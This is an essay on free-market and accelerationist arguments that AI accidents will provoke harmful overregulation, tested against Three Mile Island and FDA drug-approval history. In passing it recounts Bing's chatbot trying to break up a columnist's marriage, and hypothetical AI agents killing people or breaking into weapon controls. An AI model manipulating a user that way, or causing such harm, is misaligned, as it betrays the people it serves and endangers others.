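# Free-market and accelerationist warnings that AI incidents will trigger overreaction

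## What the warning says and who makes it

Some free-market writers and technology optimists warn that the political response to an accident with artificial intelligence (AI) could do more harm than the accident itself. They argue that a dramatic event would frighten voters and officials, the officials would adopt sweeping restrictions, and the public would lose medicines, productivity and security that AI would otherwise have brought. They cite two American precedents: what happened to nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the years of testing that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before a company can sell a new medicine.

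Much of this writing comes from American think tanks. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has worked on technology policy since the early 1990s. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. James Pethokoukis writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known accelerationist of the group. Accelerationists think that developers should build AI faster and that delay is itself a serious harm.

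### Defaults, panics and overreactions

Thierer treats most questions about new technology as a choice between two defaults. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may try a new technology without prior approval, and courts and agencies deal with harms as they appear. Under the precautionary principle, the law restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) states the precautionary principle more strictly, as a demand that creators prove the absence of "any theoretical harms". The formulation he quotes as classic, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, is milder and calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect. But Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* describes a Hawaii bill that did take the stricter form and would have required "affirmative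 proof of safety" from AI developers.

A techlash is a broad public and political backlash against technology companies and their products. A technopanic, as Thierer uses the term, is intense alarm about a technology out of proportion to its danger, so calling an alarm a technopanic means taking a position on how large the danger is. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) concede in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly.

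A rule is an overreaction if its costs, including benefits delayed or lost, exceed the harm it prevents. A strict rule such as a ban is therefore not necessarily an overreaction, and even a reporting form can be one. In symbols, the condition is C + B > Δp × H, where C is the cost of complying with the rule and enforcing it, B is the value of the benefits it delays or blocks, H is the size of the harm, and Δp is the amount by which the rule lowers the harm's probability.

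### The argument in five premises

An AI incident, for the purposes of the warning, is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or in which someone publicly shows that it could. The argument from incident to overreaction then runs as follows:

1. A vivid incident makes people overestimate the danger.
2. The public blames officials more for visible harm than for delay.
3. Officials therefore choose broad restraint in advance.
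4. The restraint outlasts the fear.
5. Its costs exceed the harm it prevents.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the standard account of how vivid events distort judgement in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). They start with the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A widely reported accident provides the example, so people rate the danger higher and say so. Listeners who know little about the subject take what they hear as evidence and repeat it, while others have doubts but keep quiet for fear of looking callous or ignorant. The talk leads to more coverage, which makes the example even easier to recall. Activists and others with a stake, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can feed this cascade on purpose. They also noted that a cascade can do good by drawing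 attention to a neglected danger. A belief that spreads fast in this way may be true or false.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe something similar in AI coverage. They date a turning point to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said the company would normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but this one became one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. Open letters about human extinction followed that spring. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that an article on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. State legislators had introduced over 90 AI bills by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. Bills are easy to introduce, however, so these counts are better evidence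 of attention to AI than of restrictions on it.

The free-market writers take their argument about blame from the history of medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an article in Chilson's newsletter, argues that FDA officials are too cautious because the public blames them when an approved drug does harm but never when patients die waiting for a drug to be approved.

Frightened officials may not impose broad prior restraint as reliably as the argument requires. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who oppose sweeping controls on AI, recall the response to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The ordinary legislative process narrowed the bill, and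 the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

Thierer himself has described an alarm that faded before Congress acted on it. In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, a May 2024 interview with Pethokoukis, he recalled a Senate hearing a year earlier at which lawmakers had welcomed proposals to license AI systems. The Senate's working group on AI had since issued a report that did not recommend general licensing. Thierer attributed the change to competition with China, pressure from the national security community and exhaustion with talk of extinction. He was still worried about the states, because Colorado had just enacted a major AI law. However, this alarm did not follow an accident, and senators might have acted differently if the news had been reporting casualties.

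The classic source for the claim that restrictions outlast the fear that prompted them is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argued that American government grows by a ratchet. In a war or depression, the public demands action and officials take on new powers. When the emergency passes, they give up some of those powers, but government still extends further than it would have on its earlier trend. Agencies and the groups that profit from them defend their gains, laws and court rulings remain as precedents, and people come to think of the controls they have lived under as normal. For example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 statute on trading with wartime enemies. Higgs drew mainly on the world wars and the Great Depression, and most conceivable AI incidents would be far smaller. He also claimed only that some of the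 expansion usually remains, not all of it.

The AI writers add evidence that ordinary rules are rarely revised. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that the government had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, points to the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which Congress has barely reformed even though it was obvious early on that the law delayed construction. He also cites the law professor Eric Goldman's argument that AI rules might lead to more rules, because compliance costs drive out small firms and the survivors grow more powerful, which invites further intervention. An article in Lawfare likewise warns that hasty technology laws become hard to change and outlast the products they were meant to regulate.

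The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that nobody has amended may still work. Some restrictions are also lifted. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software, proposed that every product contain a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions. They contrast this with federal surveillance powers, which expanded after terrorists began using dynamite and which the country came to accept.

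The case that restraint does more harm than it prevents goes back to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky attacked "trial without error", his term for the policy of allowing a new thing only once its safety is known. His first objection was that nobody can know how a trial will turn out before making it, so the policy, taken seriously, forbids everything. His second, which Reason quotes, was that if trying new things becomes more expensive, people depart less often from past practice, and existing hazards that an innovation would have reduced go on doing harm. Thierer adds that rules made in advance can miss the harms that matter, because some of them become apparent only through use.

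Chilson's newsletter applies the point to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a general-purpose model delays thousands of uses at once, whereas a drug treats only particular conditions. Developers also replace models every 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. These are good reasons to expect B in the inequality to be large, but nobody can tell whether a given rule satisfies the inequality without a figure for Δp × H, which they don't provide.

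### Who actually predicts a reaction to an incident

Writers in this debate often treat three claims as one: that fear of hypothetical harm already distorts policy, that a real incident would distort it further, and that any new AI rule is an overreaction. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and the best-known writers differ in how much they claim.

In his 2022 essay and in the primer with Weiss-Blatt and Barkley, Thierer blames bad policy on worst-case rhetoric about hypothetical harm. He does not rest the argument on a forecast of what would follow a disaster. He comes closest to such a forecast in an undated interview, R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. There he calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed, but he blames the precautionary principle and mentions no accident.

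Chilson also argues mainly from existing fear and regulation. In testimony to Congress, Chilson (2025) called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI, citing both existing rules and the threat of new ones. The newsletter's article on the FDA responds to a White House adviser's suggestion that AI models be "proven safe" before release. Its point about blame would apply even more strongly after a catastrophe, but the article does not make that argument.

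Pethokoukis goes further, though he describes reactions that have already happened. His essay on the feedback loop attributes early AI regulation to decades of dystopian films and to the techlash, with no incident involved. Two years later, in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, had already changed the political debate, whether or not the company had overstated what it could do. The incident in this case was a demonstration of capability.

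Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) contains no prediction about incidents either. In it, he calls the precautionary principle an enemy and blames it for stunting nuclear power. He also asserts that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He states this, the fifth premise, as a creed and does not weigh those deaths against any that a rule might prevent.

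Less famous texts make the prediction explicitly. *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, forecasts that some intermediate system will have a "highly publicized mishap" and that the backlash will delay artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, by at least a few decades. In the Washington Examiner, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute makes the related forecast that an administration that abandons its light touch now is likely to impose harsher rules when stronger models arrive. Frazier, with reports of harm to young people's mental health in mind, urges legislators in *Beware of panic policies* to hold back when panic is highest. Opponents of regulation are not the only ones who make this forecast. An article in Just Security interprets the nuclear precedent the same way and concludes that safety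 measures should come before the disaster.

Almost no one in the group argues that every new rule is an overreaction. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, condemned the government's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models that June, but also asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and civilian control. The newsletter opposes an FDA for AI but accepts voluntary testing, information-sharing and early access for cybersecurity defenders. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, takes it as obvious that AI is risky and asks whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises. Andreessen's manifesto comes closest to calling every new rule an overreaction, since it treats all deceleration as lethal.

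### Thierer's exception and two cases

Thierer allows precaution in some circumstances, but he has described them in two ways. In the R Street interview he accepts some form of it when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His 2022 essay lists the same conditions, adds direct threats to life and limb, and joins them with "or", which, read literally, means a harm needs to meet only one condition rather than all of them.

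A chatbot that gives bad advice shows why the "or" cannot be literal. Chatbots often make mistakes, so the harm is highly probable, and under the 2022 wording that alone would allow what Thierer calls "the most extreme precautionary controls". He plainly does not want them for a wrong answer about taxes. If the "or" is read as "and", the exception gives the result he intends. Most bad advice is correctable and none of it is catastrophic for society, so lawsuits, consumer protection law and better versions of the product can deal with it. Advice that contributes to a death is irreversible for the victim, but it still does not meet every condition on the list.

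A model that helps someone make a pathogen is a much harder case for him. An engineered epidemic would be tangible, catastrophic and irreversible, though its probability is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI may lower some barriers to information, but stress that an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill that no text supplies. If they are right, the harm is not "highly probable", so the exception does not apply when read as requiring every condition to be met.

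A rule against an unlikely disaster is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose an epidemic would kill ten million people. A rule that lowers its yearly probability by one in ten thousand prevents a thousand expected deaths a year, and a rule that lowers it by one in ten million prevents one. Reasonable people's estimates differ by that much, and the experience that would settle the disagreement is the epidemic itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded more generally that the approach to existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, replies that precaution does not automatically follow, since a halt to invention is unrealistic and computer code is hard to control. Those objections concern whether controls would work, and they do not refute Bostrom's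 point that people must survive an error to learn from it.

Thierer's judgments elsewhere suggest that severity can outweigh probability. He accepts precaution for autonomous weapons, and he wrote in a 2022 essay that governments must limit nuclear and chemical technologies, even in civilian use, because misuse would be so dangerous. He does not first require that misuse be highly probable. A model that gave real help with a pathogen would also warrant precaution by that standard. He could answer that such a model is a general-purpose tool and that precaution belongs at the laboratory stage, where Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials. This would preserve permissionless innovation for the model as long as the screening worked, but if it failed, lawsuits and product recalls could not retrieve the pathogen.

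## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Thierer accepts some limits on civilian nuclear technology, but nuclear power is his main example of an industry that precaution ruined. Many people who make this argument start with the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

### The accident and its aftermath

A pump in the plant's cooling system stopped, and the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the pressure rose. A relief valve opened and stuck open. The control panel did not display the valve's position, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping, and they switched off pumps that the core needed. About half of the core melted before engineers found and closed the valve. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, adds that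 the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse. Engineers had asked for a warning to go to every similar plant, but the request was lost in the administrative process.

The steel vessel around the core held, and little radioactivity escaped. People within 16 kilometres received an estimated 0.08 millisieverts, about what a European absorbs from natural sources in two weeks. Csereklyei reports that no study had found an effect on cancer or infant mortality, though a real effect would be very hard to detect at doses this small. The clean-up cost about a billion dollars.

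Public alarm was far greater than the radiation dose warranted. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened two weeks before the accident. Officials ordered an evacuation because of a false radiation reading, then withdrew the order. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, cites CBS News polls in which support for building new nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent after the accident in 1979, and to 34 percent after the far worse Chernobyl accident in 1986.

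The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, required much more documentation of safety-related construction. Plant owners overhauled operator training. *Three Mile Island's Three-Decade Mark*, an article in the usually market-friendly magazine City Journal, calls the result at the site's surviving reactor an "unqualified success", so some of the response was probably worthwhile. But utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. According to *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, the NRC did not approve construction of another commercial reactor until 2012.

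### Did regulation stop reactors from getting cheaper?

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer takes his account of what went wrong from J. Storrs Hall, author of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, who wrote that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power and other fields. A learning curve describes how a product gets cheaper as its makers gain experience. In the usual model, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount built doubles. Thierer worries that AI developers who must ask permission before each trial will learn less from trial and error, as he thinks reactor builders did.

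Reactors became more expensive as more were built. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, which means that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Repeating a standard design did not help either, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they studied.

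Nuclear construction costs began rising years before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for seven countries and found that costs fell rapidly at first, then began rising rapidly in the late 1960s and the 1970s. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) argues that American regulation also changed before 1979, when the industry lost the favourable political treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s, and that the change made plants safer. Hall could accept all of this, since he blames half a century of regulation and his argument does not depend on an accident. The timing is a problem for anyone who cites Three Mile Island to show what one frightening event can do.

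Orders for new reactors had also collapsed before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They had compiled the data for an earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by matching construction permits against the NRC's records of completions and cancellations. Utilities placed the last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

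Hultman and Koomey put most of the blame on the electricity market. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3 percent. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but they had 35 percent more by 1975 and still had at least 30 percent more in 1984. Interest rates approached 20 percent around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Hultman and Koomey concede that the rules adopted after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, and that regulators may have gone too far in places. But their method is based on counting dates, so it can't show how many of the 60 percent of cancellations that came after the accident would have happened without it.

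A comparison between countries gives the accident a larger role. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. Costs rose unusually steeply in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the plants. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper notes that costs and building times jumped for American plants under construction in 1979, although St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build, at a competitive price.

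In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering and her co-authors of choosing data selectively and objected to leaving out interest. The second objection matters for Hall's claim because interest accumulates on a half-built plant while its owners redesign it. Overnight costs, which exclude interest, therefore miss part of what regulatory delay adds to the cost of a plant.

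Eash-Gates and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of the cost increase regulation caused. They divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. In 1988, the Department of Energy gave many reasons for the growth in indirect costs, including the growing number of safety rules, rework to meet changing requirements, and low worker morale.

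The team then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The team attributed about 30 percent of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site, and about 40 percent to a decline in productivity that no rule directly required. In one survey of six plants, for example, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of workers' unproductive time. The remaining 30 percent came from redesign, which served both safety and other aims, so safety probably accounts for more than 30 percent of the total rise. However, the direct cost of this building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, and most of the increase came after 1987.

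One of their measurements does point to the accident, because the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. Hall is therefore partly right. Regulation was a substantial cause of rising costs, and Three Mile Island probably made it costlier, but before the accident reactors were already getting more expensive and utilities had too many on order.

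### The 72 percent decline and the plants that opened anyway

Just Security links Three Mile Island to "a 72 percent decline in nuclear reactor construction globally". The figure most likely comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose *Splitting Atoms* (2011) analysed 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents made countries substantially less likely to build reactors. The reduction was largest in democracies and in countries without a nuclear programme.

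If that is the source, the 72 percent describes a drop in the chance that a country builds a reactor, not a drop in the number of reactors. A country that was already unlikely to build one could become 72 percent less likely to do so with almost no effect on the world total. A statistical marker for the years after 1979 also picks up whatever else changed around that time, including the second oil shock and the peak in interest rates.

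Csereklyei used a different measure and reached a different result. She examined how much reactor capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, allowing for their energy use and for the tendency of countries that build reactors to keep building them. She found that Three Mile Island had no significant negative effect worldwide, while Chernobyl had one that wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Her data leave out most plants that utilities abandoned half-built after 1979, so they may miss some of Three Mile Island's effect in the United States. But worldwide construction starts had already dropped significantly from 1977, before the accident, and the overall evidence is too weak to support a claim that the accident cut global construction by almost three quarters.

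Utilities finished many of the American nuclear plants that were under construction at the time of the accident, although nobody began a new reactor in the United States for about three decades. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus repeats the common claim that the country stopped building plants after the accident, but he also notes that about a third of its fleet was under construction at the time. In Hultman and Koomey's data, completions slowed around 1980 and picked up again in the middle of the decade. *40 Years After the Three Mile Island Nuclear Disaster*, by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, cites government data showing that the number of licensed reactors peaked at 112 in 1990, eleven years after the accident.

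### What the retreat from nuclear power cost

Utilities that did not build reactors burned more coal and gas, and the air pollution shortened lives. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated the loss in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl, used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to relate nuclear plants to air pollution, and applied a standard conversion from pollution to lost years of life. They calculate that the decline after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million life years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. If each early death meant ten lost years of life, the world total would equal about 32 million deaths.

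The authors warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry avoided. The American share is especially doubtful. By 1986 no American utility had ordered a reactor for eight years, so it is hard to see how Chernobyl could have stopped many.

Even a much smaller number would far exceed the harm from Three Mile Island, and this is the best support in nuclear history for the warning about AI. But some of the loss came from high interest rates and weak demand, which would have stopped many reactors under any rules, so not all of it was due to overreaction.

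Makarin and colleagues also found that the fossil fuel industry exploited fear of nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the industry's donations to members of Congress rose, and members who received them became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising printed more articles against it. The industry acted as what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability entrepreneur, with a commercial motive. The fear may have made nuclear power less safe, because utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents.

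### When accidents lead to restriction

The severity of a nuclear accident is a poor predictor of the political reaction. The 1957 explosion of stored nuclear waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union is rated more severe than Three Mile Island on the international scale, but it happened at a military site and received very little coverage. A 1969 reactor accident at Lucens in Switzerland has the same rating as Three Mile Island, and Csereklyei found that it had no worldwide effect on reactor construction.

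Sweden reacted more strongly to the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania than to Chernobyl, which dropped fallout on Swedish soil. After Three Mile Island, the government held a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarises, attributes the referendum largely to the political parties' short-term interests. After Chernobyl, the government declined to speed up the phase-out, and about two thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010. Italy, by contrast, closed all four of its plants after Chernobyl.

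*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (lc, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, compares such a disaster to Three Mile Island rather than to COVID-19. Some people who worry about AI expect governments to do too little even after a catastrophe, because COVID-19 killed millions of people without prompting governments to prepare seriously for the next pandemic. In reply, lc argues that this comparison confuses natural disasters with industrial ones, since most people regarded the pandemic as an act of nature, whereas a company owned Three Mile Island. In lc's scenario, a large technology company sells AI agents that end up in household devices and military equipment, and the agents kill large numbers of people. Everyone would know whom to blame, politicians would compete to condemn the company, and Congress would create an oversight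 body like the FDA.

The distinction is a good one, but several readers thought that lc was too confident. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI system that broke into the controls, others blaming human hackers or terrorists, and the public still unsure a year later. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but a small one to bring little, and thought small ones more likely. Bucky also noted that voters notice the taxes that pay for pandemic preparations but hardly notice the growth that a regulation prevents. On that reasoning, a government could neglect pandemics and still severely restrict an industry.

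### How far AI resembles a reactor

Frontier models, like reactors, take so much money and specialised equipment to build that few companies can afford one. One of lc's commenters argued that regulation of AI would be "surprisingly effective" if advanced systems continue to need such hardware, but nearly useless if they can run on a ten-year-old laptop. But a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, and graphics processors, unlike bulk uranium, are available to anyone. Rules made after an accident might therefore stop the next large training run without recalling the model that did the damage.

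Reactors had only a few dozen customers to defend them, all of them utilities. Households could not tell nuclear electricity from coal power, so voters saw no loss when a utility cancelled a plant. People use chatbots and coding tools directly and would notice if they disappeared, which should make a broad ban on existing AI products harder to pass than a freeze on reactors was. A rule against future models would face less resistance because they have no users yet.

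AI also develops much faster than nuclear power. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took at least five years to build, long enough for the rules to change during construction. Developers replace AI models within about a year, so a sudden new rule would affect fewer unfinished projects. But a rule left unchanged for five years would govern several generations of models that its drafters had never seen.

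Governments could let civilian nuclear power decline and still keep their nuclear weapons. One LessWrong commenter suspected that AI would follow the same pattern, with the public barred from buying powerful chips while laboratories continued their work. But the same general-purpose AI models can serve both businesses and militaries, so officials who fear falling behind a rival country have a reason to be lenient with the companies that make them.

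### Preventing the first disaster

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in Just Security in March 2025, shares the free-market concern that a disaster could turn the public against AI and lead to rules that stifle it. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that anyone who wants AI to flourish should support measures that make the first disaster less likely. It calls for government testing of the most advanced models, a central system for reporting AI-related incidents, and plans that officials and companies agree on before a crisis. According to the article, the incident data should help legislators write narrow rules instead of blanket ones.

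The stuck valve supports this argument better than the 72 percent figure does. Engineers knew about the fault 18 months before Three Mile Island, and a working reporting system would have cost very little compared with a melted core. But advance regulation does not guarantee protection. American reactors already needed federal licences in 1979, and the licences prevented neither the accident nor the backlash.

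Thierer replies that light measures like these grow heavier. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* he describes "layer upon layer of mandates" piling up until they block progress, and he would rather deal with harms as they appear. Nuclear history partly supports him, since costs were already rising under American regulation before any famous accident. Even monitoring can raise costs. In the years around the accident, the NRC began to station inspectors permanently at reactor sites, and Eash-Gates and colleagues count their presence among the reasons construction slowed.

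## Drug approval and the cost of delay

American drug law fits the warning's timeline better than nuclear power does. Congress twice tightened drug regulation within about a year of a disaster, whereas reactor costs were rising and orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Economists have also tried to estimate how many people died because of the stricter rules.

### Two disasters and two laws

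The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, set rules for labels and let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that it did not let officials stop an ordinary drug from reaching the market. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed that it was poisonous, but no law required them. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which the FDA reviewed a new drug's safety before a company could sell it.

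Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. The American application reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, in 1960. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Kelsey knew of nerve problems in long-term users and thought the company's safety evidence inadequate. The company visited her dozens of times and called her unreasonable, but she did not approve the drug. Reports of babies born without arms or legs arrived from Europe in 1961. The drug severely injured at least 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

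Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove through controlled studies that a drug was effective, in addition to showing that it was safe. The amendments also removed the time limit for FDA decisions, gave the agency wide powers over clinical trials, and required companies to report side effects and obtain patients' informed consent.

The 1962 law's main addition, a requirement that drugs be proven effective, had little to do with thalidomide. Kelsey had blocked that drug on safety grounds, using powers dating from 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices, advertising and weak evidence that medicines worked, and his bill would probably have failed without the thalidomide scare. Free-market writers fear that legislators could similarly use alarm over an AI incident to pass a broader law they already wanted. Whether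 the 1962 law was an overreaction is a separate question that depends on its costs and benefits.

### The invisible graveyard

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful medicine or by delaying a good one. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified, and their families know whom to blame. Most people who die waiting never learn that a drug could have saved them, so critics call them the "invisible graveyard". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks, for every drug that will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for the FDA to approve it.

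Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA weighs harm from its approvals far more heavily than harm from its delays, and that fear of blame makes this bias worse. They also criticise its strong aversion to drugs whose risks are uncertain. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute who wants an FDA for AI, largely shares this premise of the warning about overreaction. She agrees that regulators have little incentive to take risks, and considers their growing caution a key reason why new drugs cost so much.

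The victims of delay are sometimes visible, however. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside FDA headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The patients knew they were dying and that companies were testing drugs that might help. If regulators held back an AI model, people who wanted to use it would know what product they were missing, but nobody could identify the patients whose illnesses it would have detected.

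### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay which argues for abolishing the efficacy requirement, describes his method. Peltzman built a model from 1948 to 1962 data to predict the number of new drugs each year from three variables. The most important was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because large sales encourage research and a drug took about two years to develop at the time. For the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16.

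Peltzman found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen along with the number of new drugs, which suggests that the law kept out good drugs as well as bad ones. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he also concluded that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the amendments' net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

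The main weakness of Peltzman's study is that it treats everything that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. By Peltzman's count, new drugs fell from an average of 44 a year in 1959 to 1962 to 17 a year in 1963 to 1966, but the timing of the drop doesn't establish its cause. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide itself may have made companies and doctors more careful. Javorsky cites an eightyfold fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research between 1950 and 2010, a decline too long for one law to explain.

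Other researchers compared the United States with Europe, where new drugs often arrived years earlier. A 1979 article on the Cato Institute's website lists the United States as the 32nd country to approve the cancer drug adriamycin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. The wait does not seem to have made American medicines much safer. Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* cites a study in which about 3 percent of approved drugs later left the market for safety reasons in the United States and Spain, and about 4 percent in Britain. It also quotes Dale Gieringer's 1985 estimate that stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths.

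These figures are good evidence that the FDA was too slow in the 1970s and 1980s. They are much weaker evidence against requiring approval at all, because the European countries also reviewed drugs before sale. The essay on FDA harm argues that later delays killed far more people than the worst American drug disaster before 1962, which killed 107. But the earlier toll is so low partly because an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market.

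The delays outlasted the fear of thalidomide, as the warning predicts. Average development and approval time grew from 6.5 years in the 1970s to 8.9 years in the early 1990s. But in 1992 Congress introduced fees that paid for more reviewers, while leaving the efficacy requirement in place. Approvals became faster, and by 1999 researchers were suggesting that the gap with Europe might be disappearing.

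### The beta-blocker example

Chilson and Thierer open *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* with beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. They write that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe did, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, the chest pain of heart disease. They add that experts estimate these and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year.

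The passage closely follows the wording of Tabarrok's article, but in the article the annual death toll refers to a different beta blocker, practolol, which William Wardell estimated in 1978 could save 10,000 American lives a year. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reported a trial of 3,038 patients in which the drug helped people recovering from heart attacks. But the investigators had to stop the trial early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen.

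Practolol tablets left the British market in 1976 (Hansard, 1978). By February 1981, British regulators had received about 2,450 reports of suspected reactions, 40 of which mentioned deaths. The minister who gave Parliament these figures warned that some reactions were coincidental and that other cases had probably gone unreported (Hansard, 1981). Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster since thalidomide.

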